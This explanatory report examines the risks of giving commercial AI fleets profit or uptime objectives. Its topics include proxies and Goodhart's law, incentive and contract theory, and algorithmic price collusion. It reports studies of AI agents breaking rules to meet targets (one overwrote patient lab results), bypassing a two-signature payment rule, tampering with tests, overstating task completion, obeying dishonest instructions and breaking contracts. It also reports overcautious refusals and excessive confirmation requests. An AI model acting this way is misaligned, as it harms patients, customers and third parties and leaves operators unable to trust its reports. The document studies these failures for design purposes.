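# Risks of giving commercial AI fleets profit and uptime objectives

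## What a commercial AI fleet is and where its objective sits

A commercial AI fleet is a large number of AI agents that one company runs to earn money. An agent here is any program that acts in the world without a person approving each action, and the agents in a fleet are usually copies of the same software. Their objective is whatever the company trains, instructs or tunes them to increase. Some companies give their agents a fixed task specification, which states the job, its limits and what counts as done. For example, a self-driving taxi might be told to take a rider to the airport, obey the traffic code and pull over if a sensor fails. Other companies give an open economic objective, which is to increase profit, revenue or some other measure of money, and let the agents decide how. Many also set a target for uptime, the share of time that the fleet is in service.

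### The fleets

Robotaxis are the most visible case. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The cars give more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. A robotaxi company needs one layer of software to drive the car and another, the dispatcher, to choose which car goes to which rider and where the empty cars wait. The company can give the dispatcher a money objective and the driving software none at all, so a question about what "the fleet" optimises needs to specify the layer.

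Trading programs are older and much faster. A market-making program offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and its owner keeps the difference. If it buys a million shares at $10.00 in a day and resells them at $10.01, the owner makes $10,000 before losses. An execution program has a more fixed task, such as selling a client's 100,000 shares by the close without pushing the price down. Other programs bet on where a price will go next. A firm may run thousands of instances across different securities, each acting in a small fraction of a second. People set the limits beforehand and review the results afterwards, but nobody approves individual trades.

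Advertising systems bring in far more money than the taxis do. Google's search advertising and related business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter, according to Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). When a page with an advertising slot loads, software runs an auction. In the simplest version, it multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the predicted chance of a click and ranks the results, so a $2 bid with a 3% chance (6 cents) loses to a $1 bid with a 7% chance (7 cents). Advertisers' own agents raise and lower the bids to get sales or sign-ups, so fleets with different owners and objectives interact in the same auction.

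Newer commercial fleets use language model agents, which are large language models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put one in charge of a small shop in the office of the AI developer Anthropic. A year later, similar agents were running its store in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a lead agent hands work to sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, while people do the physical jobs. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the advertisement, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. On most days the café makes fewer than ten sales, and the cost of running the model often matches or exceeds the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café,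 still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

### Four places for an objective

An objective can sit in a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself to take high-scoring actions more often. If the reward is the change in a trading account after each trade, the program's behavior will reflect that after some millions of trades. The reward is no longer used once training ends, but the learned tendencies remain, spread over the program's parameters, where nobody can simply read them off.

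The objective can also be a sentence in the agent's instructions. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of an office shop run by an AI agent, quotes one: "Your task is to generate profits". Anyone with access to the text can change that objective in a minute, but the instruction does not always override habits the model learned in training.

The objective can also be a number inside an optimiser, a piece of software that scores the available options by a formula and picks the highest. Suppose a dispatcher scores each waiting rider as the fare minus *w* dollars per minute of waiting. One car is free. A $30 airport fare is 12 minutes away and a $9 local ride is 2 minutes away. With *w* at 1, the airport fare scores 18 and the local ride 7, so the car goes to the airport. With *w* at 3, the scores are −6 and 3, so the car takes the local ride. Someone chose *w*, perhaps years ago, and that choice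 determines much of what the fleet does.

The last place an objective can sit is outside the software, in how engineers choose which version to release. Suppose a taxi company's managers ask for more rides per car per day. Engineers test two versions of the driving software and release the one that completes more rides, which it does by stopping less often. They repeat this twenty times. The fleet now stops less than it did because each release had to complete more rides than the one before, even though the code contains no reference to money and no instruction to avoid stopping.

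One fleet can have all four at once. The place matters for blame because each leads to different people and different records:

| Where the objective sits | Who usually sets it | Where an investigator looks | How the company changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The developer, sometimes an outside supplier | Training code and logs | Trains again |
| Written instruction | The operator | The text and its earlier versions | Edits the text |
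| Number in an optimiser | An engineering or product team | Configuration files and their change history | Edits the number |
| Company target | Managers | Memos, bonus plans, the reasons given for each release | Changes the target, then reviews past releases |

An operator that buys its software can be mistaken about what that software optimises, because the supplier sets the reward. A company target is even harder to identify, because a code audit won't find it. Commercial pressure is no substitute for direct evidence of either. Hong's figures work out to a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, which is a decent reason to want busier cars but doesn't establish what Waymo's engineers tune for.

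### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most objectives are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the operator wants. A taxi company wants to earn money by carrying people safely. Miles driven are easy to count, and at first they go up with earnings. Take an invented city where a ride brings in $15 and a mile costs $0.80 to drive:

| Miles per car per day | Paid rides | Revenue | Driving cost | Left over |
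|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | $180 | $80 | $100 |
| 150 | 17 | $255 | $120 | $135 |
| 200 | 20 | $300 | $160 | $140 |
| 250 | 21 | $315 | $200 | $115 |
| 300 | 21 | $315 | $240 | $75 |

Miles and earnings rise together in the first three rows, so a manager who had seen only those rows might reasonably set a target for miles. After that, there aren't enough riders to fill the extra miles. At 300 miles the proxy is at its highest, but each car earns little more than half of what it earned at 200.

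In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Specification gaming is a narrower idea: scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want, as when a dispatcher sends empty cars round the ring road at 3 a.m. to log miles. The result in the table's bottom row can occur without gaming, because cars sent out to find riders will also produce it once there are no more riders to find.

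Mileage and rides can also diverge in practice. In California, Waymo's miles rose 18% in the third quarter of 2026 while its rides fell 3%, according to state utilities commission data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Hubbard suggests several reasons, including a fleet that grew ahead of demand and cars preparing for new territory. There is no sign that Waymo rewards mileage, but a company that did would have counted this as an excellent quarter despite the fall in rides. Empty miles also complicate the safety statistics because they add to the denominator of the collision rate. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. Hubbard therefore also calculated collisions per ride, which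 fell by about 29%, so empty miles don't explain all of the improvement.

Profit is a better proxy than mileage because it is closer to what the owners want. It still leaves out harm to other people, and one quarter's profit leaves out a fine that comes the next year. Profit also needs a careful definition. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending business, counts unsold stock in an agent's score, while its successor counts only the money balance at the end of the year, as Epoch AI explains.

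### What changes when there are thousands of copies

A software fault in a commercial AI fleet can affect every car, whereas a human taxi driver who misreads a road sign affects only one. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two safety recalls, one over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one over cars that failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Running the same software in many cars also makes rare faults routine. A human driver who gives 20 rides a day, 250 days a year, would encounter a fault that occurs once in 100,000 rides about once every 20 years. At half a million rides a week, the fleet encounters it five times a week.

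Once a repair exists, it can spread through a fleet as easily as a flaw. Waymo had finished sending out the hand-signal update on November 6, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It had no remedy yet for the closed lanes. California barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then took its whole national fleet off freeways, so every car lost part of its service because of one shared flaw. A repair can also fail across the whole fleet at once. The federal regulator is asking whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after Waymo had sent it out. With language models, flaws and repairs can also spread between companies, because many firms build on the same few models. Anthropic warns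 of "cascading effects" if agents on similar models go wrong for similar reasons.

Trading programs, bidding agents and pricing software all face other programs that adapt to them, so tests against opponents that don't adapt can be misleading about what will happen in the market. Economists worry most about tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement because they expect retaliation if they cut them. They measure the result with an index called profit gain.

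Finally, tiny gains add up. Google's paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and the cost of each click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together, those increases make about 12%, which matches the growth in search revenue. Advertisers' demand affects the price of a click, so the 4% rise doesn't prove that software pushed it up. But an adjustment that added 1% to that revenue would be worth over $600 million a quarter, and no single user or advertiser would notice it. Harms too small to see in any one decision add up in the same way.

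### Finding the cause of an incident

When a commercial AI fleet does something bad, its profit objective is one possible cause. The others are a model too weak for the job, a software defect, and a manager's decision.

An agent's objective is more likely to have caused a harmful act if the act raised the agent's score. The agent running Anthropic's shop was instructed to generate profits, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to nearly anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. Each of these choices reduced its profit, so the objective is an unlikely cause. Anthropic points instead to inadequate tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which left it too eager to please customers.

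A second check is to keep the objective and swap in a more capable agent. If the problem shrinks, the original model was probably too weak; if it grows, the objective becomes the more likely cause. Anthropic ran a second phase of the shop with a newer model, and The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and its weeks of negative margins largely ended. That fits the weak-model explanation, but the second phase also gave the agent an AI boss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better model alone.

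Incidents often involve both a defect and a manager's decision, so an investigation should establish whether the same failure would happen under a different objective, who knew about the problem, and what they chose to do. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) covers an earlier recall, in June, of almost 4,000 cars whose software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. That is a defect, and a car with no commercial purpose would have had it too. But Waymo had halted freeway trips in the spring, and people at the company decided to resume them from the end of July. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents, without collisions or injuries. Hubbard's ride counts, which dipped around the pause and jumped in September, show a commercial motive for resuming the trips,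 but they are not evidence that anyone acted on it.

One freeway incident is harder to classify because Rivers's account is compatible with two explanations. A Waymo drove briefly on the shoulder to try to overtake police who were forming a rolling roadblock. Its planner may have put too much weight on making progress, in which case the fault would be a weight in the optimiser, or it may have misread the scene.

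## Choosing between a fixed task and an open profit goal

Whoever sets a fleet's objective has to decide how much of the job to specify and how much to leave to the agents. A company with self-driving delivery vans, for example, could give them rules that fix the loading order, the route and a brake check every morning. It could set a task with an acceptance test, such as delivering 80 parcels by 6 p.m. with a signature for each. It could ask for as much profit as possible under constraints like the speed limit and the brake check. Or it could ask for profit without stating any constraints.

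| Objective | What the operator must know beforehand | What the agent may invent | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of rules | The right action in every situation the fleet will meet | Almost nothing | A situation comes up that the rules miss or handle badly |
| Task with an acceptance test | What a finished job looks like and how to check it | The method | The agent passes the test without doing the job, or the test rejects good work |
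| Profit under constraints | Which harms to forbid and how to detect them | The method, and which jobs to take on | The agent breaks a constraint to reach the target, or does a harm that nobody listed |
| Profit alone | Whether profit counts everything that matters | Anything its tools allow | The agent makes money at someone else's expense |

Further down the table, the operator needs to know less about how to do the job and more about what could go wrong. For example, most delivery companies know how to deliver a parcel, but few could list all the harmful ways to make money with a van.

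### Rewarding one task out of two

The standard theory on this choice is about human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argue that teachers will drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Because attention is limited, a bigger reward for one task draws effort away from the others.

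Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if an employer can't measure an essential part of a job, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for the parts the employer measures well. Their model makes the strong assumption that the whole job is worthless without the essential part. They use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can't measure the builder's attention to detail, which a bonus for speed would reduce.

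Suppose an AI agent divides ten units of a van's time between trips (*a*) and safety checks (*b*), and the split is worth 10√*a* + 10√*b* to the operator. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An even split gives the highest possible value, 44.7. If the agent's reward is 10√*a* alone, it will spend all ten units on trips, and the value to the operator will be only 31.6. The agent's reward is then 41% higher than under the even split, so a manager who looks only at the reward will see a big improvement while the operator loses 29% of the value.

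The operator can fix this by requiring a minimum amount of checking, but the agent will do exactly that minimum, because more checking would mean fewer trips.

| Required checks (*b*) | Trips (*a*) | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 28.3 | 42.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 31.6 |

Requiring one unit of checks recovers nearly two-thirds of the loss, and requiring anywhere from 2 to 8 units comes within about 5% of the best result. The operator therefore needs only a rough guess at the ideal amount of checking, as long as someone can enforce the requirement.

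If the operator can't measure the checks, the minimum doesn't constrain the agent. It can log five units of checks but spend all ten on trips, which returns the value to 31.6 and leaves a false maintenance record. A bonus for logged checks would only increase the number of log entries.

The operator can still limit what it does measure. A cap of five units on trips leaves the agent with five units that it can't use to raise its score. The value is 44.7 if the agent spends them on checks, as instructed, but 22.4 if it leaves the van idle, which is worse than having no cap. The agent needs to put just 0.86 units of the spare five into checks for the cap to be worthwhile. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the more general point that constraints can substitute for incentives when performance is hard to measure.

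A fixed wage also depends on some goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it among tasks. A language model agent that follows written instructions roughly fits that assumption, but a program that learns only by reinforcement doesn't, because it learns nothing without a reward. For such a program, their advice on job design is more useful. They found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, and use strong incentives only in the first. The van company could let one agent earn its score from trips, and reserve five units of each van's time for an inspection agent whose score doesn't depend on the number of trips.

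Real agents probably fall somewhere between ignoring the checks and valuing them as the operator does. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe this with a number λ, the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the operator's true aims, drives the agent's behavior. In the van example, the agent gives 2 units to checks when λ is 0.5, for a value of 42.4, and about 0.1 units when λ is 0.9, for a value of 34.6. Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable whenever the evaluation misses a quality the operator cares about, but the loss can be small, as in the van example, where it is about 5% when λ is 0.5.

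They also argue that the gaps grow as agents get more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and testing budgets rarely grow that fast. The argument works only if a constant share of those pairs matters, which may not be true, but it is still a decent reason not to give a van's agent a payment account it doesn't need.

### Why the list of constraints is never complete

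Measuring more things and writing more constraints never makes an objective complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing AI objectives to contracts between people, which are also incomplete. The parties can't think of every circumstance, drafting takes time, and some terms are useless because no court could verify them. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop.

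People cope with incomplete contracts because they also follow unwritten terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase and will knock it over. Today's language models have learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken, so an agent built on one can fill in many of the unwritten terms, but it might still knock over the vase when it is behind on boxes.

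Leaving some goals out of an AI's objective can reduce the total value it produces. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a recommendation feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, more of one leaves less room for the others. Under the paper's formula, the best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. An optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement will raise those two to 7.1 and let the others fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total rose at first and fell only later, so an early review would have found nothing wrong.

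They prove that if the optimisation settles, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. They also give conditions under which any fixed, incomplete objective eventually does unlimited damage. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the van example, the loss stops at 13.1 because checks can't fall below zero. It wouldn't stop there if a skipped brake check could kill someone, so an operator should worry most about the omitted feature with the worst possible outcome.

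One remedy in the paper is for the agent to hold everything outside its objective constant, which works in theory but is hard to build when nobody can list what "everything" includes. The other is for the operator to review the results regularly, then change the objective to cover whatever matters most at that point, or switch the agent off. This guarantees an improvement only if the agents waste no resources and change things slowly relative to how often the operator reviews them. A weekly review might be enough for a café but not for a trading fleet, which can do damage in minutes.

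### Whether agents keep to their constraints

Profit under constraints may be a sensible compromise if the agent obeys the constraints. The rough minimum that fixed most of the van example assumed that it would. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 language models on 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model decided that the other 25 records were probably data entry errors and overwrote the lab results.

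The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the twelve models. Each scenario was worded in two ways, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made clear how much depended on reaching it. Across all the models' paired runs, agents broke the rules 34% of the time with the order and 29% without it, so softer wording doesn't help much. Ignorance wasn't the main problem either, since seven of the eleven models with violations judged at least 82% of their own to be unethical when the researchers asked them afterwards.

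These scenarios are designed as traps, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary work. Both wordings also include a target, so nobody knows how often the same agents would have broken the rules without one. The gap between models still suggests that a constraint can work well with one model and badly with another, and that an upgrade can increase violations, which rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. An operator that relies on constraints needs to test the exact model it deploys, and test again when the supplier replaces that model.

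Where the operator writes a constraint may also matter. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a task in which a payment needed two signatures and had only one. When the rule was in an internal document, the model, Gemma 4 12B, stopped twice and then paid through an exception meant for returned payments. When the user stated the same rule directly, the model refused through six further prompts. This is one task with one small model, so it shows that this can happen but not much about how often.

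Getting an agent to read the rules is only a partial fix. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange care for patients, reports permission failures in 29% of runs where the agent had read the consent guidance and 39% of runs where it hadn't. Agents in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of long rulebooks, often ran a required check and then acted against its result. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends enforcing hard limits in software outside the model. For the vans, that means a lock that keeps the motor off until the brake check is complete, which is much better than an instruction to remember the check.

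### What people ask for when the goal is open

An open goal can also suit an operator who would like some cheating to happen but doesn't want to order it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 people. Most of the experiments used a die-rolling game in which participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

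In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine. Some had to write a rule for each possible roll. Others chose a set of example reports to train the machine on, and others set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people made delegation optional, and about half of those with the option took it. The results were nearly the same:

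| How people gave the instruction | Share who were honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The effect is probably real, though the 15% in the bottom row may exaggerate it. The dial had seven settings and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people who picked at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But random picking would also have put only one in six of the dishonest participants at "maximize profit". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that the real share was between a third and a half. The main findings also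 held when the researchers used the reported rolls themselves as the measure.

In these two studies, the dial controlled a simple program that adjusted the rolls until they reached a chosen total, so no machine devised the fraud itself. The rules and the dial differed in how openly people had to ask for a lie. To cheat with rules, someone had to write down that a 1 should become a 6, while someone using the dial could just say that they cared about profit.

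The researchers then had 390 people write plain-language instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much as with explicit rules, and people didn't clearly ask the AI to cheat more. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%, even though the humans could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. In a tax game, where people reported income and 35% of it went to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% and 26%. Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

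In a further test of the die-rolling game with four models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Köbis and colleagues tried three guardrail messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting rolls "under any circumstances". They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban worked best at the end of the request, where it cut the odds of compliance by about 99%. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused to cheat under all six combinations, but the other three mostly kept cheating under every combination except the ban at the end of the request.

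In the tax game, the ban at the end of the request was again the most effective, though other messages placed there also produced mostly honest reports, except with Llama. The researchers find it discouraging that the ban works best, since someone has to write a separate one for each task. That matters less in a fleet, where thousands of copies do the same job and can share one well-written ban.

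All four models were out by the end of 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about the models that companies deploy now. The stakes were also only a few cents, and no employer or regulator was watching. Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. The findings about people are likely to last longer than those about models. In a supplementary study, participants chose between agents based on their past reports and preferred the dishonest agents. A manager who picks software releases by revenue alone could also end up choosing dishonest agents, without ever seeing a lie.

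### What rules and tests cost

Fixed specifications also have costs, which are easy to overlook because no one reports the sales a fleet missed. A van limited to a fixed list of streets is stuck when one of them closes, while an agent with a profit goal will look for another route. Someone also has to write the rules, keep them up to date and decide what they mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that different models can reach different verdicts on the same case even when the rule is clearly written.

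Agents can also follow rules too literally. In MMM-Bench, a test of running a business, one model refused customers because of how it interpreted a delivery rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that won't help people get around rules even when the rules are absurd or illegitimate. A good rule can still make agents too cautious. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gave shopping agents a written policy on when they could buy without asking. Across sixteen models, unauthorised purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points. But the agents asked for confirmation in 32% of cases instead of 4%, and their rate of missing purchases they should have made rose from 15% to 36%.

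An acceptance test avoids most of this because it leaves the method open, but good tests are hard to write. The best evidence comes from programming, where tests are unusually precise. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that coding agents have tampered with tests or hard-coded the expected answers. Tests also reject correct solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 benchmark tasks, all of which an OpenAI model hadn't consistently solved. Agents aren't yet reliable enough to write the tests themselves. When coding agents turned plain-language specifications into checks in *SpecGuardBench* (2026), the checks both caught the violation and accepted correct work on only 45% to 63% of tasks.

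The agent also should not decide whether it has completed the task. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that agents declared a task complete 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than official evaluators passed it. For a delivery van, a recipient's signature is much better evidence that a parcel arrived than the agent's own report.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a more positive case for open goals. Economists have long known that when a contract can't cover everything and the agent's decisions matter most, the best solution may be to sell the agent the firm, because an owner cares about all the consequences. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for the results of the whole business as well as its own narrow task. They suggest that software for tagging photographs might also take account of advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity. Such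 a system would have some reason to avoid an offensive label that nobody had thought to forbid.

This is a good argument for a broad objective but a weaker one for a bare profit goal. A human buyer loses money when the firm pays a fine, but an AI agent has no money of its own, so a fine affects its behavior only if it lowers the agent's score. Likewise, a promise affects its behavior only if breaking it lowers the score. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language model agents negotiated contracts with each other and broke them when it was convenient.

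### Which conditions favour each choice

A list of rules is the right choice when situations are few and familiar, mistakes are serious or permanent, and what they damage is hard to measure. Brake checks and payment approvals meet these conditions. So do decisions about when to stop, and the rules for those need particular protection from any target for money or uptime. Rules work badly as the whole objective for an unpredictable job, but few operators need to use them that way.

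An acceptance test suits work that is easier to check than to describe, provided that someone other than the agent does the checking. It also helps to limit what the agent can spend. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes specifications that set limits on resources and time as well as quality terms. A van company whose acceptance test is "80 parcels delivered by 6 p.m." should also cap the agent's spending on tolls and check that a sample of the parcels arrived intact.

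A profit goal with constraints makes sense when the fleet will meet many unforeseeable situations and the serious harms are few enough to list and measure. The constraints can be rough, as the van example shows, but software outside the agent should enforce them wherever possible. The operator also needs to check that an honest agent can reach the target. The clinical trial agent needed 50 patients and had 30, so it could only fail or cheat.

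Many fleets should give a profit goal to the agents whose results are easy to measure and fixed rules to the agents that do inspections. A profit goal alone is hard to justify outside a simulation or a small trial, where the agent has few tools and a small budget and any losses fall on the operator. In most other cases, its only advantage is that it saves the effort of writing down the constraints.

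## Letting a learning algorithm set prices

Giving a pricing agent a bare profit goal is fairly safe while rivals keep competing, because the agent changes only one number, the operator can count the results every day, and a bad price mostly hurts the operator's own sales. But when several sellers let learning programs set their prices, each program may learn to keep its price high because this earns more as long as the others do the same. Customers can then end up paying nearly what a cartel would charge, even though nobody told the programs to collude and they never exchanged a message. Economists have produced this result many times in simulations, but they disagree about how far it applies to real shops.

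### Why a seller might not undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model of a market with two sellers. Each product costs 1 to make. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and the share who buy from seller 1 follows a formula called logit demand:

share of seller 1 = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = e^(4 × (2 − price))

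The 2 stands for product quality, the 4 for how sharply customers respond to price, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit per period is its price minus 1, multiplied by its share.

The competitive price in this market is 1.473. If both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing only its own price. A cartel maximizing joint profit would charge 1.925. But if one seller charges 1.925, the other earns the most in that period by charging about 1.66.

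| Situation | Seller's price | Seller's share of customers | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the cartel price | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller undercuts a rival at 1.925 | 1.66 | 62% | 0.412 | 0.200 |

Undercutting raises the seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.412, so it pays if the rival doesn't retaliate. If the rival retaliates by charging the competitive price forever, the seller gains about 0.074 once and loses about 0.115 in every later period.

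Whether that deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Colluding forever is worth 0.3375 / (1 − δ). Cheating once and then competing forever is worth 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229 / (1 − δ). Colluding is worth more if

δ > (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which makes colluding worth 6.75 and cheating only 4.65.

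Tacit collusion depends on this threat, so high prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding. A seller might charge too much because it has misjudged its customers, but then it would have a reason to cut the price as soon as it noticed. A tacitly colluding seller has no such reason, so its high prices can last. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and sellers can collude tacitly without one.

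The condition shows only that high prices can last once sellers have reached them. Charging the competitive price forever is also stable, even for very patient sellers. Some economists doubt that sellers could settle on one high price, and on a way to punish cheating, without talking to each other.

### How Q-learning works

The programs in the experiment used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a state, which is the information the program uses to choose an action. Here, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each column is an action, here one of 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. With 225 possible pairs of prices, the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and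 choosing the best prices afterwards.

In each period, the program looks up the row for the last pair of prices and usually picks the price with the highest value. Both sellers set their prices at the same moment. The program receives its profit and updates the single cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the new experience. It was 0.15 in the main experiment.

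A small example with invented values shows how this rule can produce high prices when the program's reward is its own profit. Both sellers have been charging about 1.93. In that row of the table, the value is 6.40 for staying at 1.93 and 6.50 for cutting to 1.66, so the program cuts and earns 0.41. The best value in the next state, where it has just undercut its rival, is only 6.00, because on earlier visits the rival responded with a low price of its own. The new value for cutting is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.00), which is 6.44. The next time the program cuts, the value falls to 6.39, below the 6.40 for staying high, so after that the program keeps its price at 1.93.

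The program sometimes picks a price at random, which is called exploring, because it would never learn about most prices if it always picked the one that looked best. The chance of exploring starts near 100% and shrinks over time. In the main experiment, it was still 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single program in an unchanging environment, under fairly mild conditions. They have no such guarantee for two programs that learn at once, because each program's environment changes as the other learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to use simulations to find out what happens.

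### What the programs learned

The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions eventually reached that point.

To compare the results, they used the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

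The profit gain is 0% if the sellers earn what they would at the competitive price, and 100% if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The average was between 70% and 90% across all the combinations. In the main experiment it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.320 per period, which is 44% above the competitive level.

The result also survived a good many changes to the market:

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
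|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, small swings | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Less than 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Price range reaches down to just below cost | More than 60% |

The more interesting check removed the conditions for tacit collusion. With a discount factor of 0.35, which is too low for retaliation to deter cheating, the profit gain fell to 16%. A gain of about 12% can arise simply because the exact competitive price isn't among the 15 options and the programs settle on the next one up. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate, also gained only slightly more than that. If the high prices had come from poor learning, they would probably have persisted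 in these cases too, so the results are decent evidence that retaliation matters.

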